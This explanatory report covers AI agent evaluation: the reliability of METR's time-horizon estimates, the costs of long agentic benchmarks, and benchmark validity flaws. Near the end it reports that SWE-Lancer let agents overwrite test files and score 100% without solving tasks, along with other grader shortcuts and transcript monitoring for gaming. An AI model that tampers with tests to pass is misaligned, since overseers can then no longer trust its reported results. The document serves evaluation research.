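METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, was partly a response. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of these, and the rest had estimated lengths. Long tasks are costly to build and to time. In a comment on abstractapplic's *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025), Thomas Kwa of METR explained that the team had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars.

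The larger suite narrowed the intervals. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper bound fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The new estimate is 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. But the new mix of tasks also changed the estimates. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6. METR had also changed the software that runs its evaluations, but it attributes only a small share of the changes in the estimates to that.

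For the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra gives an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice as long as any task in the suite. Of the 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths over eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. When an agent can do most of the longest tasks, the data don't show the task length at which its success rate falls to one half, so that length has to be estimated from the fitted curve. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

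On November 20, 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold a year. A 40-hour week is longer than any task in the older suite, Time Horizon 1.1, so that suite could not have supported the one-week figure.

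Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks bear on whether AI can take over AI research, where someone has to decide what is worth testing before any program can check an answer.

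Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers behind *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, called the more creative tests a welcome change and said the weak results did not surprise him. Two such tasks are a small sample of work that requires judgment, but the results are a reason not to assume that an agent said to handle "a week of work" can do every week-long task.

### Does difficulty rise steadily with human time?

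In METR's formula, every doubling of the time a person needs for a task adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's public data, which cover 228 tasks and 26 models.

Nguyen and Fithian used item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers, with AI models as the students. They let difficulty follow a flexible curve in the logarithm of human time, one that could rise or level off but not fall, instead of forcing it to follow a straight line.

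The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a typical 30-minute task in the suite is little harder for an AI model than a typical 2-minute one. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as tenfold improvements.

Both of Nguyen and Fithian's new statistical models beat a close variant of METR's on all 12 measures of accuracy in predicting results on held-out tasks. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and a few of those horizons moved outside METR's original 95% intervals. This mostly corrects the historical record, since the leading models passed that range long ago. But Nguyen and Fithian also warn that longer tasks may not continue the straight line. If difficulty levels off again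 somewhere beyond 30 hours, agents' horizons could grow quickly through that range without the agents improving much, and if difficulty steepens, real progress could look like a stall. METR's November update includes longer tasks, which makes this a current concern.

They also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into human time. Strangely, once they rescaled the axis, the result was almost identical to METR's chart, and closer to it than their own time horizons were. The straight-line formula may therefore be a good measure of general ability on these tasks even where it is a poor measure of time. They do not dispute the exponential growth.

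### How uncertain are the human times?

Nguyen and Fithian took METR's task lengths as given. METR examined those lengths in a March 2026 sensitivity study and found that about 80% of individual human attempts fell within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates fell within a factor of 4. A task that an expert estimated at 12 hours could easily have a true length of 4 hours or 40.

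Errors of this kind inflate the strongest agents' horizons, which depend most on the longest tasks. METR is more likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks with the longest listed times, just as the top scorers in an exam are more likely to have been lucky.

To estimate the size of the effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to a task suite with no noise. With this correction, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes. METR puts little weight on the exact number because nobody has observed the noise-free condition. For leading models in general, it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

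*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, includes the failed human attempts that METR leaves out of its averages. Leaving them out makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. In the earlier example, three people finished in 2, 4 and 8 hours and a fourth gave up after 12. If the fourth would have needed at least 12 hours, the task's length rises from 4 hours to at least 5.3. Across the suite, counting failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

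One correction lowers the horizon and another raises it, but neither is precise enough to calculate the net effect. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias because METR has not released the necessary data. If METR's stronger professionals tended to take the harder tasks, the longest tasks would look too short compared with the rest, and that could change the doubling time.

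### What do METR's other choices change?

In the same study, METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon calculated from these improved results fell from 12 hours to 9.

This happens because of the shape of the curve. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, where a steep curve would predict almost certain success. Fitting those failures makes the curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the easy failures makes the curve steeper, which shortens the 50% horizon and, in this case, nearly doubles the 80% horizon to over 2 hours. METR (2026) had already acknowledged a related problem in a note on limitations. Because the curve has only two parameters, an agent that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

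METR tried about ten other curves. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The curve that best predicted results on unseen task families used a single slope for all models.

The choice of tasks mattered more. About 15% of the suite is public, so METR repeated the analysis with only the private tasks. Most models' 50% horizons moved by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. Almost all the drop came from a handful of public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR saw no sign that the model had memorised them. METR guesses that Opus 4.6 is just good at optimisation problems like these.

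| Analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 h |
| All failures under 15 minutes changed to successes | 9 h |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

Even the lowest of these is just inside the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In partial defence, METR says its published uncertainty was already wide enough to cover most reasonable choices. I find that fair, but people rarely quote the interval with the headline number. The changes also mostly lower recent 50% horizons, which suggests that 12 hours was on the high side.

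The 80% horizon is more disputed. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR overstates it about tenfold, because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. METR's alternative curves mostly raised it. Part of the disagreement may be about what the number should mean. METR fits its curve to easy and hard tasks together, so the fit already reflects some of that variation. Anyone who needs an agent to succeed 80% of the time should test it on their own tasks before relying on either estimate.

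A small task suite is also easier to game. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of 1 to 4 hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks, all on publicly known topics. A developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without intending to. One reply was that the evidence for exponential growth comes from six years of models and similar trends in other datasets, so a few gameable tasks can't overturn it. That answers the objection to the trend, but a developer could still have gained an unfair lead over a rival.

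### Are the tasks too tidy?

METR rates its tasks on sixteen kinds of "messiness". According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the average task has 3.2 of the sixteen and none has more than 8. METR says the tasks differ systematically from real work because they have automatic scoring, a clearly defined scope and little outside context.

Some evidence from real work suggests that agents' horizons are much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how AI performs in their own research work. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

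The horizons in that comparison were converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rather than measured by METR, so part of the gap could come from the conversion. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. But an error in the conversion would have to be enormous to explain a factor of 33 by itself, and other evidence also suggests a gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

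METR accepts much of this criticism. Its original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of using automatic scoring. Its main reply is that time horizons in other domains are very different but follow similar exponential trends.

A critic writing in Transformer, a publication about AI, is not persuaded, because many of the human times in those other domains are guesses by the people who labelled the tasks, the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI companies train hard for all of them. Benchmarks that share a flaw provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones. The same caution applies to METR's own suites, Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1. Zhao notes that they have 155 tasks in common, so agreement between them is not an independent replication.

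Naam also challenges the growth rate, arguing that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. This evidence covers only four months at one company. If the difference persists, METR's trend could be correct for tidy tasks and still mislead people about how fast agents are taking over ordinary work.

### Why the trend is sturdier than one model's horizon

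If every human time in the suite were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor. Correcting the error would move all the points on METR's logarithmic chart down by the same distance, leaving the slope unchanged. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so with a doubling time of 3.6 months, the correction would make the dates at which models reached each level a little over four months later. Even a tenfold error would shift those dates by only about a year.

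Errors that affect only the newest models change the slope, but usually not by much. The horizon doubled about 7.5 times between GPT-4 (about 4 minutes) and Opus 4.6 (12 hours). METR's noise adjustment reduces Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, or about 0.6 of a doubling, which makes the doubling time calculated from those two models alone about 9% longer.

The choice of tasks and dates has a larger effect. For models released since 2023, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days with its original suite and 131 days with Time Horizon 1.1. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Using only models released since 2024 shortens the 131 days to 89. The 3.6 months in the November coverage, about 110 days, lies between those two estimates, so it isn't evidence that progress has recently sped up or slowed down. All of these figures imply rapid growth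 on this kind of task, but they lead to very different projections. Over a year, the horizon would grow about 7-fold with a doubling time of 131 days and about 17-fold with one of 89 days.

A single model's time horizon is less certain than a trend across many models. METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of error, often a factor of 2 in each direction, so horizons of 10 and 14 hours are a poor reason to prefer one model over another. Because METR gives its agents largely the same tasks, a buyer would learn more by comparing the two models' results on each task.

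## What does a long evaluation cost, and can it be made cheaper?

Comparing two models task by task means running both on every task, preferably several times, since one run is weak evidence. This is cheap when each task is a short question, but when a task takes hours, one run can cost more than $100. Building the task can cost far more than running it.

In December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. The range is a simulated company network that an agent tries to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards disabled, succeeded in every completed run. The median run cost $168. The quickest of the 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a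 Network on Its Own?* (2026). Twelve runs at the median price would cost roughly $2,000.

Experts had spent five months building the range, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026). Even one specialist working for five months at $150 an hour would cost about $120,000, or 60 times as much as the runs. AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved for some time, but the models solved it at the first attempt. AISI will now need a harder range to tell the strongest models apart.

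### Where the money goes

Besides model tokens and task building, an evaluator pays for machines, grading and human baselines. The shares vary a lot.

According to AISI's guide for evaluation engineers, the machines must provide a safe place to run untrusted code, a way to log calls to model providers and, for some models, the processors to host them. If the agent's job is to improve other AI models, its experiments can cost more than its tokens. In a test by METR (2026), agents spent up to $10,000 per run trying to speed up the training of a small language model. Graphics processors (GPUs) for their experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs.

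A benchmark's protocol sets a minimum cost for running it. MLE-bench, an older benchmark, gives an agent 24 hours on a GPU for each of 75 data-science competitions. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, calculates the cost of one agent attempting every competition once. The GPU time comes to 1,800 hours, or $2,700 at $1.50 an hour, and tokens for OpenAI's o1-preview brought the total to about $5,500.

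PaperBench asks an agent to replicate 20 research papers from scratch. Tokens for o1, an early reasoning model, cost about $8,000. Grading with the smaller model o3-mini added $1,320, and the whole run came to about $9,500. Grading with o1 instead would have cost about $16,600, twice the cost of the agent's tokens. These models are now about two years old, and token costs would be different for a newer one. The protocol also requires GPU time, which doesn't get cheaper when tokens do.

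Paying people to attempt the tasks is also expensive. Two attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take specialists 3,200 hours. At $150 an hour, wages would come to $480,000, and recruitment, supervision and failed attempts could easily push the total past $1 million. This expense helps explain why METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January suite.

### Why tokens grow faster than steps

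A language model keeps no memory of a run between turns. At each turn, a simple scaffold sends it the whole transcript so far, and the provider charges for all of it as input. Suppose a run has 200 turns, and each adds 2,000 tokens of messages, commands and results. The run contains only 400,000 tokens of new text. But the model reads 2,000 tokens on the first turn, 4,000 on the second and 400,000 on the last, which adds up to

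2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 2,000 × (200 × 201 / 2) = 40.2 million tokens.

A run of 400 turns would need about 160 million input tokens. Doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the input.

Caching makes this much cheaper. The provider stores its processed version of text from earlier requests and charges less when the next request begins with the same text. Discounts vary, but suppose repeated text is 90% cheaper and storage is free. The 400,000 new tokens cost the full price and the other 39.8 million cost a tenth of it, so the total bill is the same as for about 4.4 million tokens at full price. The table uses input prices that Kapoor and colleagues recorded in September 2025 for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

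| Model and price per million input tokens | 200 turns, no caching | 200 turns, 90% off repeated text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, $15 | $603 | $66 |
| GPT-5, $1.25 | $50 | $5.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, $0.10 | $4.00 | $0.44 |

Newer models have different prices, but the ratio between the columns depends only on the discount. The table leaves out the cost of the text the model writes, which is small here. If a quarter of the new tokens were output, that output would add $7.50 at Opus 4.1's price of $75 per million output tokens.

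Caching is the only saving that doesn't affect the measurement, because it doesn't change what the agent sees. But the cost still grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, so 400 cached turns would cost 3.8 times as much as 200. A scaffold can slow this growth by summarising or deleting old text, but the evaluator is then testing an agent with a worse memory, which may have lost a detail it needs later.

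### Does spending more buy a better score?

Kapoor and colleagues published unusually complete cost figures for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, for which they ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or just under $2 each. The same software launched every agent, logged its calls to models and calculated the cost of its tokens. It ran on hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours.

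Costs vary very widely around the $2 average. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives the leaderboard's costs for one sweep of each benchmark, after the leaderboard team had added more runs. The costs for six benchmarks are below.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Median sweep | Most expensive sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Helps airline customers | 50 | $22 | $180 |
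| USACO | Solves programming-contest problems | 307 | $56 | $276 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces published research | 45 | $66 | $510 |
| GAIA | Answers questions that need web research | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes open-source software | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | Uses live websites | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |

Many of the expensive evaluations were poor value. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold cost $1,577 and succeeded on 40% of tasks, while GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold cost $171 and succeeded on 42%. That is about $13 per success for the first agent and $1.36 for the second. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that on GAIA, one agent cost $2,828 and scored 28.5%, while another cost $1,686 and scored 57.6%.

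More reasoning didn't reliably help either. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the higher setting scored the same or worse in 21 of them. This is weak evidence that extra reasoning does harm, because each configuration had only one run, and chance alone would produce about as many same-or-worse scores if reasoning made no difference. The "high" setting was also modest for the Claude models, at 4,096 tokens of reasoning.

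Newer agents seem to make better use of large budgets. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that tests with fixed budgets can systematically underestimate what agents can do, especially newer models. Some of AISI's evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. On The Last Ones, an earlier range that would take an expert about 20 hours, AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, so a single model could use up to a billion tokens.

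Both findings can be true, since some of the 2025 agents wasted tokens on bad scaffolds, while a strong agent in a suitable scaffold can use tokens to make progress. They have opposite implications for an evaluator's budget, because a tight limit saves money on agents that are making no progress but also stops agents that were about to succeed.

Running each task several times multiplies the cost. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that eight runs per task would raise the leaderboard's bill from $40,000 to about $320,000. Eight runs is the minimum needed to estimate pass^8, but the extra runs would add no new tasks, so the uncertainty from the choice of tasks would remain.

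### Why agent benchmarks don't shrink a hundredfold

Researchers have succeeded in making *static* benchmarks, in which a model answers questions but takes no actions, much smaller. Running HELM, a suite that Stanford released in 2022, cost as much as $10,926 in fees for one model. A later analysis cut the computation 100- to 200-fold and kept nearly the same ranking of models. Another project reduced MMLU, a set of 14,000 exam-style questions, to 100 questions, with an error of about 2% in the estimated score.

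Those benchmarks had thousands of overlapping questions. A hundredfold cut to the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 would leave less than one task. Agent tasks also overlap less than one might expect. Ndzomga found that the average correlation between agents' results on one task and their results on another was 0.30 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and only 0.03 on Online Mind2Web. Removing tasks doesn't make the remaining ones shorter, and results on each still vary from run to run.

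Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that earlier agents solved in 30% to 70% of attempts, because a task that nearly every agent passes, or nearly every agent fails, does little to distinguish them. The reasoning comes from item-response theory, the family of methods that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's data. If an agent passes a task with probability *p*, the information one run gives about its ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 when *p* is 50%, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and less than 0.05 at 95%.

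The filter removed 44% to 70% of tasks on seven benchmarks. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports this as a 2 to 3.5 times reduction, slightly more than the 1.8 to 3.3 times that the percentages imply. Ndzomga estimates that the filter would save about $450 of the roughly $800 it costs to run a typical agent on the leaderboard's benchmarks. The estimate assumes that all tasks in a benchmark cost the same, but tasks of medium difficulty may well cost more than easy ones.

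The small set of tasks preserved agents' rankings well, but not their absolute scores. For agents in scaffolds that were not used to choose the tasks, the rank correlation with the full benchmark averaged 0.93, where 1 would be an identical order. Even when Ndzomga used the best selection method for each benchmark, the small set explained only 65% of the variation in full scores for such scaffolds, compared with 90% in the easiest test.

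The high rank correlations are weaker evidence for the filter than they seem, because a field that includes both very weak and very strong agents is easy to rank. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 101 agents, randomly selecting the same number of tasks worked just as well as the filter. On Online Mind2Web, the filter clearly beat random selection, with a rank correlation of 0.92 compared with 0.81. But a customer choosing between the top two agents already has too few tasks on which their results differ, and halving the benchmark leaves even fewer.

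The filter also discards the tasks that matter most for some purposes. Failures on easy tasks show that an agent is unreliable, and new abilities first appear on very hard tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed the Zero Energy range on every attempt, so a filter based on its results would have dropped it just before GPT-6 Astra solved it every time. Ndzomga recommends running all the tasks when capabilities jump, and also for the first five to ten agents, because the filter needs their results to choose tasks. The method failed on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark where only four of 65 tasks fell in the middle band.

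### Stopping early, skipping steps and sharing results

AISI's open-source tool optstop keeps all the tasks eligible but reduces the number of repeat runs instead. For each task and group of tasks, it tracks a credible interval, the range that probably contains the model's true performance. It stops sampling when the interval is narrow enough or has stopped changing. If an estimate remains noisy, optstop completes all the planned runs.

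*Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind the tool, reports that the tool removed 57% to 97% of planned trials from an evaluation with 200 items and ten repeats of each, leaving between 60 and 860 of 2,000 trials. AISI found that the estimated scores hardly changed, but it tested the tool on public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, where each question needs only a single answer. An agent evaluation with 66 tasks and three runs of each has only 198 trials, so far fewer can be cut. AISI accepts that the tool removes fewer trials from smaller evaluations, though removing each one matters more when a trial takes hours.

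Stopping early is most dangerous when success is rare. If an agent breaks into a network in 1% of attempts, there is an 82% chance that 20 attempts will all fail, and an evaluator who stops there may conclude that the agent can't do it. The tool requires more data when estimated success falls below 1%. Stopping early can also miss rare failures, so an evaluator who needs pass^8 can't stop after three successful runs, even if the average looks stable.

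Another way to save money is to leave out part of the work. PaperBench has a cheaper version, Code-Dev, in which the agent writes the code for a replication but nobody runs it to check whether it reproduces the paper's results. This halves the token cost to about $4,000 and cuts grading from $66 to $10 a paper. It is also a major limitation for a test of replication, because the grader can no longer catch code that looks right but crashes or gives the wrong numbers.

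Sharing transcripts lets several groups use the same runs. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* points out that a developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist may all pay for overlapping tests because each publishes only a final score. It proposes a common format for detailed results, and claims that using each expensive run twice would save more than all compression techniques combined. That claim seems too strong, since using runs twice halves the cost at best and Ndzomga's filter more than halves it on most benchmarks. Still, Ndzomga could do the study only because two leaderboards had published results for every task. Old transcripts can answer new questions about old agents, but they can't show how a new model behaves or how the old one would behave in a different scaffold.

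### Plotting success against cost

A single score doesn't show how much the evaluator spent to get it. Kapoor and colleagues plot accuracy against cost and mark the *Pareto frontier*, the agents that no other agent beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. The most expensive model was on the frontier in only one of their nine benchmarks. They also plot accuracy against tokens because prices change quickly; OpenAI's o3 became 80% cheaper after its release. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier in three of eight benchmarks but on the dollar frontier in only one. If a report gives both token counts and dollar costs, readers can recalculate the costs when prices change.

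An evaluator can also draw a curve for one agent, showing how often it succeeds within each budget. If every run has a limit of $100, the evaluator can estimate success at $20 by counting any run that hadn't finished by that point as a failure. One set of expensive runs gives the whole curve. This method can underestimate the agent at low budgets, since some models don't submit an answer until the budget is nearly gone and might have answered sooner under a tighter limit.

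The high-token end of such a curve is often based on the fewest runs. For three of the models on The Last Ones, AISI averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five between 10 million and 100 million. If results vary equally from run to run in both ranges, the margin of error is about 1.7 times as wide with five runs as with 15.

METR (2026) proposes a way to compare such curves with human work, and argues that money is a more natural common scale than time for agents and people. METR's time horizon doesn't fully specify how much an agent may spend, which matters more as agents keep improving at budgets close to a person's wages. An agent's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which it and a person would make equal progress on the same problem. The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it.

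METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. From interviews with two leading contributors and a judge's estimates, METR estimated that a 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500. Six agents then started from a record set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizons were zero. GPT-5.5's horizon was about $2,300 and Claude Opus 4.8's about $3,300, for speed-ups of roughly 1% and 1.5%. People had put about $250,000 worth of labour into the contest by then.

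The horizon depends heavily on the human side of the comparison:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Changing the $2,500 assumption tenfold changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, and at the low end the ranking of the two models reverses. METR considers the figure highly uncertain and probably too low, because it leaves out earlier research and time spent thinking about ideas. The contest's maintainer judged only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's fit to merge into the project. The curves are more useful than the single number because readers can add a line for their own estimate of human performance.

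According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR hadn't tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, and even stronger models now exist. METR expects the measure to stop working eventually, because the curves for agents and people will never cross if an agent is better value at every budget.

### Are longer tasks getting more expensive per hour?

Ord, who proposed the constant-risk model of agent failure, asked whether time horizons are growing only because developers spend more. In December 2025 he took a METR chart of time horizons at different budgets and divided each budget by the horizon reached. At their cheapest, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 per hour of human work, compared with $120 for a software engineer. They cost far more near the limit of their abilities, where GPT-5 cost about $120 per hour at a two-hour horizon and o3 cost $350 per hour at a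 1.5-hour horizon. Ord saw moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best performance was rising exponentially.

The strongest objection to Ord's method is that dividing the budget per task by the 50% horizon makes the hourly rate look too high. To reach a given horizon, an agent has to solve some tasks much longer than that horizon, and the budget has to be large enough for those. METR's data on individual runs show GPT-5 solving tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, whereas Ord's method needs a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range. Successful runs on tasks near each model's horizon cost about 3% of what a person would charge, with no upward trend. Horizons also kept doubling about every three months when the analysis counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of the human price. As Ord acknowledged, METR's chart also used estimated prices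 for the OpenAI models, which had the highest rates.

The run-by-run figures are also biased, because they count only successful runs, and agents may succeed mostly on cheap tasks. Including failures raised the median cost for some reasoning models but didn't create an upward trend. The objection looks right about the typical cost of a success, but Ord's figures are closer to what an evaluator has to budget for, since nobody knows in advance which runs will be cheap. Neither calculation includes the cost of having a person check the agent's work or covers the models of late 2026.

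### Who can afford to check?

A university group can still run a small benchmark on one agent for less than $100. A study that compares six models on PaperBench, with three sweeps each, would cost more than $150,000 at the older prices. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that academics, journalists and even government institutes now reach the limits of their budgets before the limits of their technical ability. If developers are the only ones who can afford reliable tests, outsiders have to trust the scores that developers report.

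Limited budgets also affect which evaluations researchers run. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half as much as everything else combined. Several foundations and Princeton University funded their work, and OpenAI gave them free credits to test its models. There is no sign that this support affected the results, but an independent leaderboard that depends on credits from the companies it ranks has a potential conflict of interest.

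Falling token prices will reduce only some of these costs, because task builders and human experts don't get cheaper when models do. The most sensitive tests also require access to both the test environment and a suitable model. An outside group could pay for a dozen attempts at Zero Energy with $2,000, but it could run them only if AISI shared the range and OpenAI provided a model without its safeguards.

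## When does a passing score not mean the task was done?

An evaluation can give some runs the wrong grade. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, describe an extreme case from the original τ-bench, where an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and an agent based on GPT-4o passes 35%.

The do-nothing agent does so well because 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. A good agent would look up the booking, read the fare rules and refuse. The grader checks that the database ends up unchanged, so it also passes an agent that never opened the booking.

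The 38% is like the score a student could get by guessing in a multiple-choice exam, so a score of 45% looks much less impressive next to it. It doesn't mean that real agents' scores were 38 points too high, since a capable agent can pass the same tasks for the right reason.

### Is the task wrong, or the grader?

Zhu and colleagues separate two conditions. *Task validity* means that an agent can succeed at a task if, and only if, it has the ability that the task is supposed to test. *Grader validity*, which they call outcome validity, means that the grader passes exactly the runs that succeeded. Either condition can fail in both directions:

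| | Undeserved pass | Undeserved failure |
|---|---|---|
| Task | τ-bench: doing nothing is enough when the request is impossible | WebArena (website tasks): limits on how often agents could contact a site stopped them from finishing |
| Grader | KernelBench (code for graphics processors): the tests varied the input's values but not its shape, so faulty code passed | OSWorld (computer use): websites had changed, so the grader looked for page elements that no longer existed |

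The grader errors were large. KernelBench overstated the share of correct code by about 31 percentage points. In OSWorld's Chrome section, 13 of 46 tasks had broken, and one leading open agent scored 28 points too low.

The two conditions can be hard to tell apart. Zhu and colleagues present the do-nothing agent as a failure of task validity, but the checks they say it violates apply to the grader. A developer could fix the problem by removing the impossible tasks, but then the benchmark would no longer test whether an agent refuses when it should. A grader that required the agent to tell the customer which rule forbids the change would keep that test.

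### What does the Agentic Benchmark Checklist ask for?

Zhu and colleagues turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, drawing on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience building benchmarks. The checklist has three parts, covering tasks, graders and reporting.

Developers of agent tasks should specify tool versions, clear leftover data between runs, prevent the agent from accessing the answers, and freeze the environment at release. They should also provide a reference solution to show that the task is possible, and investigate odd results in pilot runs. If agents keep failing an easy task, it may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard tasks, those tasks may have a shortcut.

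The checks on graders depend on the method:

| Grading method | What the developer should check |
|---|---|
| Matching text | Equivalent wordings pass, but "not X" doesn't count as "X", and an agent can't pass by listing every possible answer |
| Software tests | People have verified the tests, which cover edge cases and give the same result each time |
| Comparing the final state | Every acceptable end state passes, unrelated changes show up, and trivial changes don't match |
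| Judge | There is evidence of its accuracy, consistency and agreement with people, and it resists manipulation |
| Numerical quality measure | An agent can't get a high score without doing the work |

Under the reporting checks, developers should release their data and code, estimate the effect of any flaws they couldn't fix, and give margins of error and suitable baselines.

When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, seven had flawed tasks, seven had flawed graders, and all ten fell short on reporting. The worst flaw was in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software jobs, where agents could overwrite its test files and score 100% without solving anything.

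Every item on the checklist counts for one point, whether the flaw is a missing version number or an unprotected test file. A benchmark's checklist total therefore doesn't show how wrong its scores are, which is why Zhu and colleagues also ran experiments on individual flaws. In CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, one grader searched a log for a command without checking that the command had run. That flaw alone inflated scores by 32.5 points.

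Newer benchmarks use the checklist during development. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes pilot runs that exposed shortcuts, which the developers then closed. A separate agent now calculates scores on test data that the agent being tested cannot reach, and another reads every transcript for signs of gaming. The developers say their main remaining gap is the lack of a human baseline.

### What did repairing Terminal-Bench change?

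A benchmark can contain defective tasks even after careful checks before release. The developers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 checked its tasks using human reviewers, language models and deliberate attempts to cheat. Within months, its issue trackers had more than 50 open reports of defects. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues audited all 89 tasks, found defects in 28, and released the repaired set as Terminal-Bench 2.1 (*Benchmarks as Software*, 2026).

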